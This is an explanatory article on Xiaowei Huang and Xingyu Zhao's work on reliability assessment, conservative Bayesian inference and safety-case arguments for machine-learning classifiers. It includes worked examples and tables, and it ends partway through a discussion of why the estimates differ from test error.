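# Xiaowei Huang and Xingyu Zhao on reliability assessment and safety arguments for machine learning

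## Why test accuracy and robustness proofs do not show that a system is safe

The computer scientists Xiaowei Huang and Xingyu Zhao study what would justify relying on a neural network where its errors can do harm, such as in a car that reads traffic lights or an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so engineers have no full written specification to check it against. Instead, developers usually report how often the network answers correctly on a set of test examples, or prove that small changes to a particular input don't change its answer. Huang, Zhao and their co-authors think a safety claim needs both kinds of evidence, weighted by the conditions in which people will use the system. Even then, the result supports only one part of an argument about the whole system.

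Huang and Zhao came to machine learning safety from different fields. Huang worked on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish how a program behaves. At Oxford, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues built one of the first tools to apply it to image classifiers. They described the work in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) and presented it at a verification conference in 2017. Huang is now Professor of Computer Science at the University of Liverpool, where he founded a laboratory for trustworthy autonomous systems. Zhao's field is software reliability, the statistical study of how often programs fail in use. He took his doctorate in London under Bev Littlewood and Robin Bloomfield, and has published with Littlewood and with Lorenzo Strigini, another reliability researcher. According to Wuhan University's page *Xingyu Zhao*, he joined the university in 2026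 as a full professor in safe AI and is also an honorary associate professor at Warwick.

Three papers hold the core of their joint work:

- Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, proposed combining evidence from a network's development with records of its operation. They presented it at SafeComp, a computer safety conference. The co-authors were Alec Banks and James Sharp of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), Valentin Robu and David Flynn of Heriot-Watt University, and Michael Fisher of Liverpool.
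- Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, gave a procedure for estimating a classifier's error rate. This was a paper for the AISafety workshop, with Banks, Flynn, Victoria Cox of Dstl, and Sven Schewe and Wei Huang of Liverpool.
- Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended that procedure and built a safety argument on it. *ACM Transactions on Embedded Computing Systems* (TECS) accepted the article in 2022 and published it in 2023. Yi Dong and Wei Huang contributed equally as lead authors. Vibhav Bharti of Heriot-Watt and Sen Wang of Imperial College London joined the earlier team of Cox, Banks, Zhao, Schewe and Xiaowei Huang.

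### Safety cases

All of this work contributes to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Safety cases help people decide whether to certify a system, and UK regulation requires them for nuclear energy.

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For the underwater vehicle, the claim might be that it will not hit the pipeline. The argument might be that it stays clear if its camera system recognises the pipeline in time, and that its sonar stops it if the camera system fails. The evidence would be trial results for the camera system and the sonar. But the argument also depends on an assumption that the trial results cannot establish by themselves, for instance that the trial water was as murky as the water at the site. Such an assumption is a side-claim and needs its own support.

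Engineers usually draw these arguments as diagrams. The 2020 paper uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which a strategy breaks a goal into smaller goals until each rests on a piece of evidence, called a "solution". The TECS article uses Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which has a similar structure with plainer names. CAE also has five standard argument steps: dividing a claim into parts, replacing its object with an equivalent one, making a vague term precise, calculating a value, and attaching evidence directly.

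### Error rates in use

Reliability engineers describe the conditions of use with an operational profile (OP), the probability distribution of the inputs a system will receive. For a system that acts only when called on, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, they estimate the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. For self-driving cars, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a probability of failure per driving scenario.

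For classifiers, the 2021 papers adapt the pfd into the probability of misclassification per input (pmi), the chance that a classifier mislabels an input drawn from the OP. Written $\lambda$, it is

$$\lambda = \int_{\mathcal{X}} I(x)\, Op(x)\, dx$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs. The indicator $I(x)$ equals 1 where the classifier is wrong and 0 where it is right, and $Op(x)$ is the probability density of input $x$ in use. The integral is the total probability of the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. In the SafeComp paper, Zhao and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers call this quantity the generalisation error, provided that the error is defined over the OP.

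The OP can affect reliability as much as the classifier does. Suppose the vehicle's classifier mislabels 1% of images from clear water and 20% of images from murky water. At a site where 90% of images are clear, its pmi is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 2.9%. At a site where only 30% are clear, it is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.20, or 14.3%. The same network misclassifies images about five times as often at the second site. A test set split evenly between clear and murky images would give 10.5%, which is wrong for both sites.

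One simplification is already present in this definition. It treats successive inputs as independent draws, which consecutive frames from a camera are not.

### Robustness and the correct label

Robustness is how far a model's output stays the same under small changes to an input. The yes-or-no version asks whether any input within a small distance of the original gets a different label. If one does, it is an adversarial example. The probabilistic version asks what share of the nearby inputs keep the label. For a model $\mathcal{M}$, a small region $\eta$ and a label $y$, Dong and colleagues define it as

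$$R_{\mathcal{M}}(\eta, y) = \int_{\eta} \mathbf{1}[\mathcal{M}(x) = y]\; Op(x \mid \eta)\, dx$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\mathcal{M}(x) = y]$ equals 1 when the model labels $x$ as $y$ and 0 otherwise, so the integral is the probability that the model gives the label $y$ to an input drawn from that region during use.

Neither version requires the label to be correct, so a classifier that labels every image "dog" is perfectly robust but useless. The TECS paper therefore uses astuteness, which is robustness measured against the correct label, and unastuteness, which is one minus astuteness. It takes the term from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) but changes the meaning slightly. In the 2020 paper, a classifier is astute at a point only if it labels every nearby input correctly. A classifier that mislabels 1% of them is not astute at that point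 by that definition, but has an astuteness of 0.99 by the TECS definition.

Astuteness is hard to measure because nobody has labelled the nearby inputs. Huang and Zhao therefore rely on r-separation, a property defined in the same paper, which means that inputs with different correct labels lie at least $2r$ apart. If it holds, an altered image that stays within $r$ of a labelled one can reasonably be given the same label. Yang and colleagues checked four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), SVHN (house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet (larger photographs). They measured distance as the largest change to any single pixel value, and found the closest pair of training images with different labels in each dataset, leaving out a few duplicates and very noisy images. The last two columns below are derived from their figures.

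| Dataset | Usual radius in robustness tests | Smallest distance between classes (2r) | r | r divided by usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 18 |

Both 2021 papers mistakenly state that $r$ is normally 3 to 7 times the usual radius. That range applies to the full distance between classes, $2r$, and only for the first three datasets. The error matters little, since $r$ is still larger than the usual radius in every row, and the TECS experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 use the correct, halved values.

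A bigger worry is that the property may not hold outside these datasets. Yang's group measured finite, fairly clean datasets and say they cannot determine the underlying distribution. The smallest distance in a dataset can only stay the same or shrink as images are added. Blurred pictures of two different objects from a robot's camera might be closer together than anything in CIFAR-10.

### What the two kinds of evidence leave out

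Test accuracy estimates the pmi well only if the test set resembles the OP, and often it does not. Developers tend to collect balanced data, with plenty of examples in every category, because they want the model to do well on all of them and may not know how people will use it. Accuracy also counts every error equally, even though mistaking a red light for green is more dangerous than mistaking green for red, which mostly causes a delay.

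The number of tests also limits what test accuracy can show. If a classifier makes no errors on $n$ independent inputs, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below roughly $3/n$. A perfect score on 10,000 images therefore supports a claim of at most about 3 errors in 10,000, and a claim of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 images without a mistake. For rare and serious events, the number of tests needed becomes impractically large. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) cite a RAND Corporation analysis of this type, which found that showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers would take 275 million miles without a fatality.

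A robustness proof can be conclusive, but it covers very little. The 2016 verification method exhaustively searches a region around one image and is guaranteed to find a misclassification there if one exists, for the kinds of change the user has specified. Huang and colleagues called a network "safe" for that image if the search found none. They noted that a classifier's correctness was traditionally measured by its probability of error, weighted by the distribution of inputs, but they deliberately set that measure aside to study individual decisions. Their definition also compares the network's answers for the altered images with its own answer for the original, so a network that is consistently wrong throughout the region counts as safe.

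Even robustness proofs for many images cover little of what the system will see, because a new photograph will rarely be close enough to an old one for its proof to apply. Exact verification is also computationally hard and, according to Huang's University of Liverpool page, does not scale to production networks. A result of "not robust" also doesn't show whether adversarial examples fill half the region or a billionth of it.

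Even if we knew the pmi exactly, we still wouldn't know whether the vehicle is safe. Misclassifying a pipeline does no damage if the sonar stops the vehicle in time, and even a very accurate classifier can't protect the vehicle if its answers arrive too late. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) makes the general point that safety is a property of a system, not a component, because it depends on redundancy, fail-safes and human oversight, which no test of the model captures. In the same paper, published five years after the first of the joint papers, he describes how to rigorously turn evidence about a model into claims about a system as an open research question.

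### Why the claims are probabilities

Engineers have long argued over whether it makes sense to give conventional software a probability of failure. One objection is that software does not wear out. It fails because of design faults, and a given input either always triggers a fault or never triggers one. The standard reply is that the randomness lies in which inputs arrive. A stronger objection is that the failure rates demanded of critical software are so low that no feasible amount of testing could confirm them.

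In the SafeComp paper, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the controversy and favour using probabilities for machine learning. Their reason is that arguments about its inherent uncertainty are naturally stated that way. This reason needs more support, because a trained network with fixed weights is normally as deterministic as any other program, so the first objection and its reply apply equally to both. The better reason is that nobody expects a classifier to be free of errors. The developers of a small conventional program can reasonably aim for no faults, and can sometimes prove that they have met the specification. An image classifier has no complete specification and is certain to make some mistakes, so the question is how many and of what kind.

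On robustness, Dong and colleagues similarly argue that every practical application tolerates some risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of a violation is below a required threshold. They add that it can seldom be shown to be zero. Their argument seems right for noise, bad lighting and other natural causes. It is much less convincing when someone is trying to fool the system, because an attacker does not draw inputs at random from the operational profile and needs only one that works. Zhao accepts this distinction and assigns worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety.

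The second objection, about the amount of testing, applies fully to neural networks. Answering it requires evidence from outside the tests. The 2020 paper looks for this evidence in the network's development, using a cautious form of statistics called conservative Bayesian inference.

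## The 2020 framework: combining development evidence with operating experience

In the SafeComp paper, Zhao and colleagues present a safety argument for a neural network whose weights stay fixed once it is in use. The top claim is that the network is sufficiently safe. To support this claim, the assessor lists the properties that matter for safety in the application, such as reliability, robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy, and argues that the network has each of them. Zhao and colleagues work out the argument in full only for reliability.

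The reliability goal is a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no higher than a required figure, which engineers derive from the needs of the whole system. Nobody can observe the pfd directly, so the goal also has to include a level of confidence, meaning how sure the assessor is, given the evidence, that the pfd is low enough. A typical claim would be 95% confidence that the pfd is at most 1 in 1,000.

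The assessor first bases confidence in the network on how developers built and checked it, then updates that confidence using the operating record. Zhao and colleagues think this matches how organisations already manage risky systems. When there is little evidence, the operator accepts the remaining risk and restricts how people use the system. As the operating record grows, the operator can relax the restrictions.

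### What development contributes

To connect development with reliability, they split the network's generalisation error, which is the pfd under its machine learning name, into three parts:

$$G(\mathcal{N}) = \underbrace{G(\mathcal{N}) - G_{\text{arch}}}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{G_{\text{arch}} - G^{*}}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{G^{*}}_{\text{Bayes error}}$$

Here $G(\mathcal{N})$ is the error of the trained network, $G_{\text{arch}}$ is the lowest error that any network with the same architecture could reach, and $G^{*}$ is the lowest error that any classifier at all could reach. Each part belongs to a different stage of development:

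- The Bayes error exists because some inputs have no single correct label. Two people may label the same blurred image differently, and no classifier can agree with both. Developers estimate this error, at least implicitly, when they decide whether to use a network and when they prepare the data.
- The approximation error depends on the architecture, such as the number of layers, so developers reduce it when they construct the model.
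- The estimation error is what training has failed to achieve with that architecture, so developers reduce it by training better.

Suppose a network mislabels 6% of inputs, the best network with its architecture would mislabel 3%, and the best possible classifier would mislabel 1%. The estimation error is then 3%, the approximation error 2% and the Bayes error 1%. In practice, developers can measure only the total, and only roughly.

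Zhao and colleagues say that the ultimate goal of development is to bring the estimation and approximation errors to zero. They call a network that might have achieved this "possibly perfect", a term they adapt from work on conventional software by Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues define perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment, and apply the idea to software simple enough for this to be plausible. Nobody can be certain of perfection, but good development can justify some probability of it. For a network, this is the probability that only the Bayes error remains.

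The analogy is weak because engineers have no full specification against which to prove a network correct. The SafeComp paper cites research on training methods that find the best possible fit, but the best fit to the training data need not have the lowest error on the inputs the network receives in use. Zhao's later work is also less hopeful. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) write that self-driving software cannot be expected to be fault-free, and they set a "safe enough" target for it.

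### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics is a standard way to combine earlier evidence with an operating record. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of values the pfd might have, and updates it with the record. But nobody has evidence for a complete distribution. The prior's exact shape hardly matters if the record contains many failures, but safety-critical systems rarely fail. With few or no failures, the result can depend heavily on details of the prior that the assessor chose for convenience.

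Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, introduced conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to avoid this. The assessor states only what the evidence can justify. The SafeComp paper lists four typical forms:

- The expected pfd is no higher than some value.
- The pfd is at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $\theta$.
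- The pfd is exactly zero, with confidence $\theta$.
- The probability of passing $n$ tests is at least some value.

Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and CBI finds the one that gives the least favourable result after the update. The result may be the expected pfd, the confidence that the pfd meets a required bound, or the probability of getting through a number of future demands without failure. Each combination of statement and prediction needs its own mathematical solution, and the SafeComp paper notes that some are still unsolved.

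The case of a required bound and no failures is short enough to derive here. Let $X$ be the unknown pfd. The assessor has confidence $\theta$ that $X \le \varepsilon$ and wants to claim that $X \le p$, where $p$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. The system then handles $n$ independent demands without failing, which has probability $(1-x)^n$ if the pfd is $x$. By Bayes' theorem, the updated confidence is $A/(A+B)$. Here $A$ is the total of $(1-x)^n$ over pfd values up to $p$, weighted by the prior, and $B$ is the same total for values above $p$. The worst prior makes $A$ as small and $B$ as large as possible:

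1. A probability of $\theta$ must lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$. It adds least to $A$ if all of it lies at $\varepsilon$, where a flawless record is least likely. So $A$ is at least $\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n$.
2. The other $1-\theta$ can lie anywhere above $\varepsilon$. Any of it between $\varepsilon$ and $p$ would support the claim, so in the worst case all of it lies above $p$.
3. Above $p$, a flawless record is most likely when the pfd is only just too high. So $B$ is at most $(1-\theta)(1-p)^n$.

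This gives

$$\Pr(X \le p \mid n \text{ demands without failure}) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The following illustration is not from the papers. Suppose the assessor wants 95% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.001, and the development target $\varepsilon$ was 0.0001. The formula gives these requirements:

| Prior confidence θ that the pfd is at most 0.0001 | Failure-free demands needed |
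|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,710 |
| 0.5 | 3,270 |
| 0.8 | 1,731 |
| 0.9 | 830 |
| 0.95 | 0 |

The classical calculation, which uses no prior, requires 2,995 tests. An assessor with 90% prior confidence therefore needs less than a third as much testing, while one with 50% needs slightly more than the classical figure. The 95% also has a different meaning in each calculation. In the classical one, it means that a system with a pfd above 0.001 would have at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. In the Bayesian one, it is the probability that the pfd is low enough.

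Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the same formula to the RAND Corporation's question of how many miles self-driving cars must drive to demonstrate their reliability. The classical answer was 275 million miles without a fatality. Under CBI, the required distance falls to 69 million miles if the assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, but rises to 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident. They suggest that the 90% confidence might come from a simple backup system, containing no machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional methods, in which case the large reduction depends on evidence about the backup system rather than the network.

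Under CBI, no amount of failure-free operation supports a bound stricter than $\varepsilon$, because the whole of $\theta$ might lie between that bound and $\varepsilon$. A single failure in the record can also reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero. If the assessor has not ruled out a pfd of zero, the worst prior puts all of $\theta$ there, and the failure then rules that value out. When Zhao and colleagues extended CBI in 2019 to cover records with failures, they therefore added a lowest credible failure rate. For fatal accidents they used $10^{-15}$ per mile, since a tyre can burst however good the software is.

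Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe conservatism as relative, because the worst prior changes with the evidence and the claim. In the illustration with 830 failure-free demands, the worst prior for the bound puts the doubtful 10% at a pfd of 0.001. The worst prior for the probability of passing the next 100 demands puts that 10% near 0.0013, which gives about 98.6%. Using the worst prior for one question to answer another makes the answer too optimistic. These priors are the least favourable beliefs that the assessor's evidence has not excluded, not a description of what the assessor believes.

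### A bound from verified regions

CBI needs values for $\varepsilon$ and $\theta$, and the SafeComp paper gives one example of deriving them from robustness proofs. Suppose all possible inputs lie on a line. A verification tool has proved that the network's answer stays the same within some distance of each labelled input, and these intervals cover part of the line. If every point is equally likely in use, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of the line left uncovered, then the network's error is at most $\varepsilon$. Errors can occur only in the gaps, and the network may well be right about many of the inputs there. The paper's text calls this limit a "lower bound", but the inequality beside it correctly gives an upper bound.

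The bound holds only if the verification tool works correctly and every input in an interval has the same true label as the input at its centre. $\theta$ is the assessor's confidence in those assumptions. The argument also depends on the network labelling each central input correctly. A robustness proof doesn't establish this, and the paper doesn't mention it, but developers can easily check it for labelled data.

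The bound is useless for images. The handwritten digits in MNIST have 784 pixels, so with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, the possible images fill a 784-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A proof that allows each pixel to change by up to 0.1 covers a smaller cube with sides of length 0.2. Its volume is $0.2^{784}$, or about $10^{-548}$ of the full cube. Proofs for all 60,000 training images would cover at most about $10^{-543}$. Almost all of the cube would remain uncovered, so the upper bound on the network's error would be practically 100%.

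Zhao and colleagues chose equal likelihood only for illustration and say that other distributions could replace it. Replacing it would help, because almost all of that cube is visual noise that no camera will record. But the assessor would then have to know how likely a new image is to fall inside a verified region, and the example doesn't show how to find this out.

### Judgement and changing conditions

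The most obvious objection to CBI is that $\theta$ rests on judgement. CBI makes conservative assumptions about everything the assessor leaves unspecified, but it uses $\theta$ as given. Zhao and colleagues reply that every decision based on a safety case involves judging how far to trust its claims, whether or not anyone writes down a number. This is true, but it doesn't help the assessor choose between 0.5 and 0.9, and in the illustration above that choice changes the requirement by 2,440 demands.

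To make the judgement more disciplined, Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, recommend formal methods for eliciting expert opinion, like those US nuclear risk assessors used when they lacked data. They also advise recalculating the result for every value of $\theta$ that remains defensible. If the conclusion changes across that range, the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

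CBI also assumes that the pfd stays constant. A new version of the network, a different place of use, or looser operator's restrictions can change it. Loosening the restrictions exposes the network to inputs that were missing from its record. The SafeComp proposal includes loosening them repeatedly, so this problem would arise even if nobody altered the network.

In the vehicle study, Zhao and colleagues extended CBI to two failure rates, one for the old conditions and one for the new. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles in one city and the company wants to move it to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the record carries over completely. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs about 19 million more miles without a fatality. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the original test. The extra miles are needed because the assessor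 starts with 90% confidence in the safety target for the first city, but for the second has only the weaker belief that it is probably no more dangerous. The extension answers the objection, but the additional driving could make frequent updates very expensive.

### Correlated demands and incomplete records

The formula also treats demands as independent. In the SafeComp paper, Zhao and colleagues wrote that the effect of this assumption was believed to be negligible when failures are rare or absent, and called for further studies. Salako and Zhao (2022) contradicted that belief in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, finding that assuming independence can make assessments "extremely optimistic".

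They used a model with one extra quantity, the probability that a failure follows another failure. In the extreme case where this probability is 1, the system either fails on every demand or never fails. A pfd of 0.001 then means a 99.9% chance of passing any number of tests. If the assessor thinks such clustering is even slightly possible, a flawless record could mean either that the system is very reliable or that its failures cluster and the testers haven't encountered them. As the record grows, a system with a small rate of independent failures becomes less likely to have produced it, but a system with perfectly clustered failures does not. The guaranteed confidence therefore rises at first but eventually falls towards zero.

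In the earlier illustration with $\theta = 0.9$, adding just a 5% probability that demands are positively correlated makes the guaranteed confidence peak at about 92.9% after roughly 2,200 demands, so it never reaches 95%. In their companion paper, Salako and Zhao found that confidence does not collapse like this if the system might be fault-free, because a perfect system would also pass any number of tests. With 90% confidence in perfection and the same 5% doubt, confidence levels off at about 94.7%. But this exception is of little use for neural networks, which are almost never fault-free.

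Real failures will seldom cluster as perfectly as they do in this worst case. An assessor can also investigate the likely causes, such as tests that were too easy or a checking procedure that missed failures. For image classifiers, though, correlation is normal. A classifier that fails to recognise a pipeline in one camera frame will probably fail in the next, so a thousand consecutive frames are much weaker evidence than a thousand separate encounters.

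Operating records can also lack detail. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. They compare an assessor who knows only that a failure happened with one who also knows its type, and show that the assessor with less information can reach the less cautious conclusion. In one of their scenarios, the monitor makes about $9 \times 10^{11}$ correct decisions and then fails once. To regain 95% confidence, the assessor who knows the type needs about $10^{13}$ further correct decisions, about a thousand times as many as the assessor who doesn't.

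This is because knowing the type of failure allows a worse prior. Suppose the failure was a false alarm. The evidence may be consistent with a prior in which an acceptable monitor almost never raises false alarms and nearly all its rare failures are missed hazards. Under that prior, a false alarm strongly suggests that this monitor is not acceptable. An assessor who knows only that one failure occurred cannot draw that conclusion. These numbers of decisions are far beyond any practical test, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size. When the types are missing, the remedy is to calculate the confidence for every possible combination of types and use the lowest.

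The value of even a detailed record depends on the method for recognising failures. If the monitor makes the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to reconstruct it in simulation. Salako and Muhammad's method does not account for errors in that reconstruction.

### What the SafeComp paper leaves undone

Zhao and colleagues do not apply their full argument to a real network, and their numerical examples are hypothetical. They also exclude networks that continue to learn in use. For interpretability, they suggest measuring the probability that an explanation of the network's answer agrees with a human's explanation, but for fairness and privacy they only advise defining a suitable probability and applying the same method.

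The largest gap is between development and the prior. They acknowledge that only robustness proofs give them a quantitative link between development activities and the network's error, and they otherwise expect to rely on expert judgement and experience with similar networks. The bound from robustness proofs fails for images, so an assessor of an image classifier has no calculated value of $\varepsilon$ to start from. The 2021 papers try to supply one by estimating the error in many small regions of the input space and weighting each estimate by how often inputs from that region occur in use.

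## The reliability model: weighting local robustness by expected use

Huang, Zhao and their co-authors call their procedure for estimating a classifier's error rate a reliability assessment model (RAM). Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, presented the first version, and Dong and colleagues extended it in the TECS article. The assessor divides the input space into $m$ small regions, called cells, and calculates a weighted sum:

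$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

Here $Op_i$ is the probability that an input in use falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the cell's unastuteness, the share of its inputs that the classifier mislabels. The total $\lambda$ is the pmi.

An invented classifier with three cells shows what the weights do:

| Cell | Probability in use | Unastuteness | Contribution to pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
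| A | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.0060 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0200 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.0266 |

The plain average of the three unastuteness values is 0.0737. Dong and colleagues call this the average cell unastuteness (ACU). It is almost three times the pmi here because the classifier does worst in the cell that people use least.

### The four steps

The two papers explain the RAM with a problem set by Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points in a unit square, and each belongs to one of two classes, which might stand for red and green traffic lights. The task is to put an upper limit on the chance that a classifier mislabels the next point.

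The assessor starts by dividing the square into cells. Each cell needs a single correct label so that the assessor can tell which answers in it are errors. If r-separation holds, a cell narrower than $r$ cannot contain inputs with different labels. Dong and colleagues estimated $r$ at 0.004013 from the distances between points with different labels. They made the cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250, or 62,500 cells. This assumes that the $r$ found in the data also holds for inputs that nobody has collected. If later data put two labels in one cell, they set that cell's unastuteness to 1, the worst value. This precaution has no effect at first because they chose a cell width that keeps existing points with different labels in separate cells.

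Next comes the probability of each cell. The method is kernel density estimation, which places a smooth hump on every data point and adds the humps together. For one-dimensional data, the estimated density at $x$ is

$$\widehat{Op}(x) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_j}{h}\right)$$

where $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are the data points, $K$ is the shape of the hump and $h$ its width. Multiplying the density at a cell's centre by the cell's area gives $Op_i$. Repeating the estimate on resampled data gives its variance. The data need no labels, which makes them cheaper to collect, but they must represent the operational profile. Dong and colleagues concede that training data often don't, and suggest reweighting them, adding simulated or historical data, or updating the profile during operation.

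The assessor then estimates each cell's unastuteness by drawing random inputs from it and counting the classifier's errors. If the cell contains labelled data, the assessor uses their label as the correct one. Most cells contain none, and for these the assessor uses the classifier's most frequent answer, assuming that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell. With two classes, this assumption ensures that the most frequent answer is correct, but with ten it does not. Suppose a classifier labels 15% of a cell's inputs correctly and gives the other 85% the same wrong label. It beats random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time, but its most frequent answer is wrong, so the measured unastuteness is 0.15 instead of 0.85. If it gives every input in a cell the same wrong label, the measured unastuteness is zero. Dong and colleagues call the assumption strong and propose that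 people label the regions where it might fail, though they have no method yet for finding those regions.

Drawing random inputs from a cell also requires choosing a distribution within it. The RAM treats all inputs there as equally likely. Zhao's 2025 guide to probabilistic robustness recommends matching the distribution to the conditions of use, case by case, but an assessor rarely knows what that distribution is. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Zhao co-wrote without Huang, tests how much the choice matters by training a small network to search for a damaging distribution of noise within a fixed limit. Of the images that one CIFAR-10 classifier had labelled correctly, 97.2% stayed correct under uniform noise but only 76.3% under the noise found by the search, so the failure rate was more than eight times as high.

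Wang and colleagues' estimate is not a guaranteed worst case, although they describe it as conservative. They estimated robustness at 76.3% using noise that could depend on both the image and its label. When they let the noise depend on the label alone, robustness fell to 64.9%. The less restricted search could have chosen that same noise but evidently failed to find it.

Finally, the assessor adds up the cells. Let $p_i$ and $u_i$ be the estimated probability and unastuteness of cell $i$, and let $s_i^2$ and $t_i^2$ be the variances of those two estimates. The estimated pmi is $\hat{\lambda} = \sum p_i u_i$, and its variance is

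$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(u_i^2 s_i^2 + p_i^2 t_i^2 + s_i^2 t_i^2\right)$$

Treating the total as normally distributed gives an upper bound of $\hat{\lambda} + z\sqrt{V}$, with $z = 1.96$ for 97.5% confidence. In the three-cell example, with exact weights and 10,000 sampled inputs per cell, the bound is 0.0278.

The variance formula assumes that all the estimates are independent. Dong and colleagues admit that this is hard to justify and adopt it mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. In the Siemens example it is clearly false. The humps are 0.2 wide, fifty times the width of a cell, so neighbouring cells share almost the same density estimate and the same error in it. Ignoring this dependence makes the bound too tight if the classifier's mistakes lie close together.

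### The version for images

Nobody can examine every cell of an image space. Dividing the brightness of each of MNIST's 784 pixels into just four ranges would produce about $10^{472}$ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore changed three of the steps.

They compress images with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one reduces an image to a few numbers (8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10) and the other rebuilds the image from them. They then estimate the operational profile by estimating the density of the images in this compressed space. Each point, turned back into an image, becomes the centre of a region in which every pixel may change by up to 0.3 for MNIST or 0.1 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1.

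Errors within a region may be too rare for simple sampling to find. The assessor instead uses a method that Stefan Webb and colleagues published in 2019, which splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. The assessor finds the 10% of samples closest to a wrong label, generates new samples at least that close, and repeats. Six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. Around one MNIST image, Dong and colleagues estimated an unastuteness of about $6 \times 10^{-19}$.

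They then sample $k$ regions at random and take a weighted average:

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{w_1 u_1 + \dots + w_k u_k}{w_1 + \dots + w_k}$$

The weight $w_i$ is the estimated probability of region $i$, and $u_i$ is its estimated unastuteness. The variance for this version includes only the variation from the choice of regions, on the assumption that errors in the density and robustness estimates are negligible.

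### The published estimates

The next table compares the reported pmi with each model's error rate on its test set. The last column is derived from the other two. Adversarial training means training on inputs altered to fool the model.

| Dataset and training | Test error | Reported pmi | Test error divided by pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 0.0180 | 0.004891 | 3.7 |
| Synthetic points, sparse | 0.0800 | 0.008290 | 9.7 |
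| Synthetic points, dense | 0.0079 | 0.005249 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, normal | 0.0235 | 0.000474 | 50 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.0212 | 0.000177 | 120 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 0.0854 | 0.3152 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.1628 | 0.0968 | 1.7 |

In the Siemens example, the ACU is 0.002982, lower than the pmi, because errors cluster near the class boundary, where the data are also densest. On the sparse synthetic data, where the profile is nearly flat, the ACU is 0.008025, close to the pmi.

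Dong and colleagues also applied the RAM to CORONET, a decision-tree model that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. CORONET has only 11 inputs, so they could compare the RAM's estimate with one from 100,000 simple random samples, and the two agreed. This supports the sampling method, but it is weaker evidence for the image version, which depends on an autoencoder and a far sparser sample.

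### Why the estimates disagree with test error

The gaps in the table need explaining, because test error is already an unbiased estimate of the pmi if test inputs come from the operational profile. In the workshop paper, Zhao and colleagues describe ordinary accuracy testing as a standard estimate of this kind, whose drawback is the number of samples it needs. That drawback is minor for MNIST. At a pmi of 0.000474, the classifier should make about 5 errors on 10,000 test images, but it made 235.

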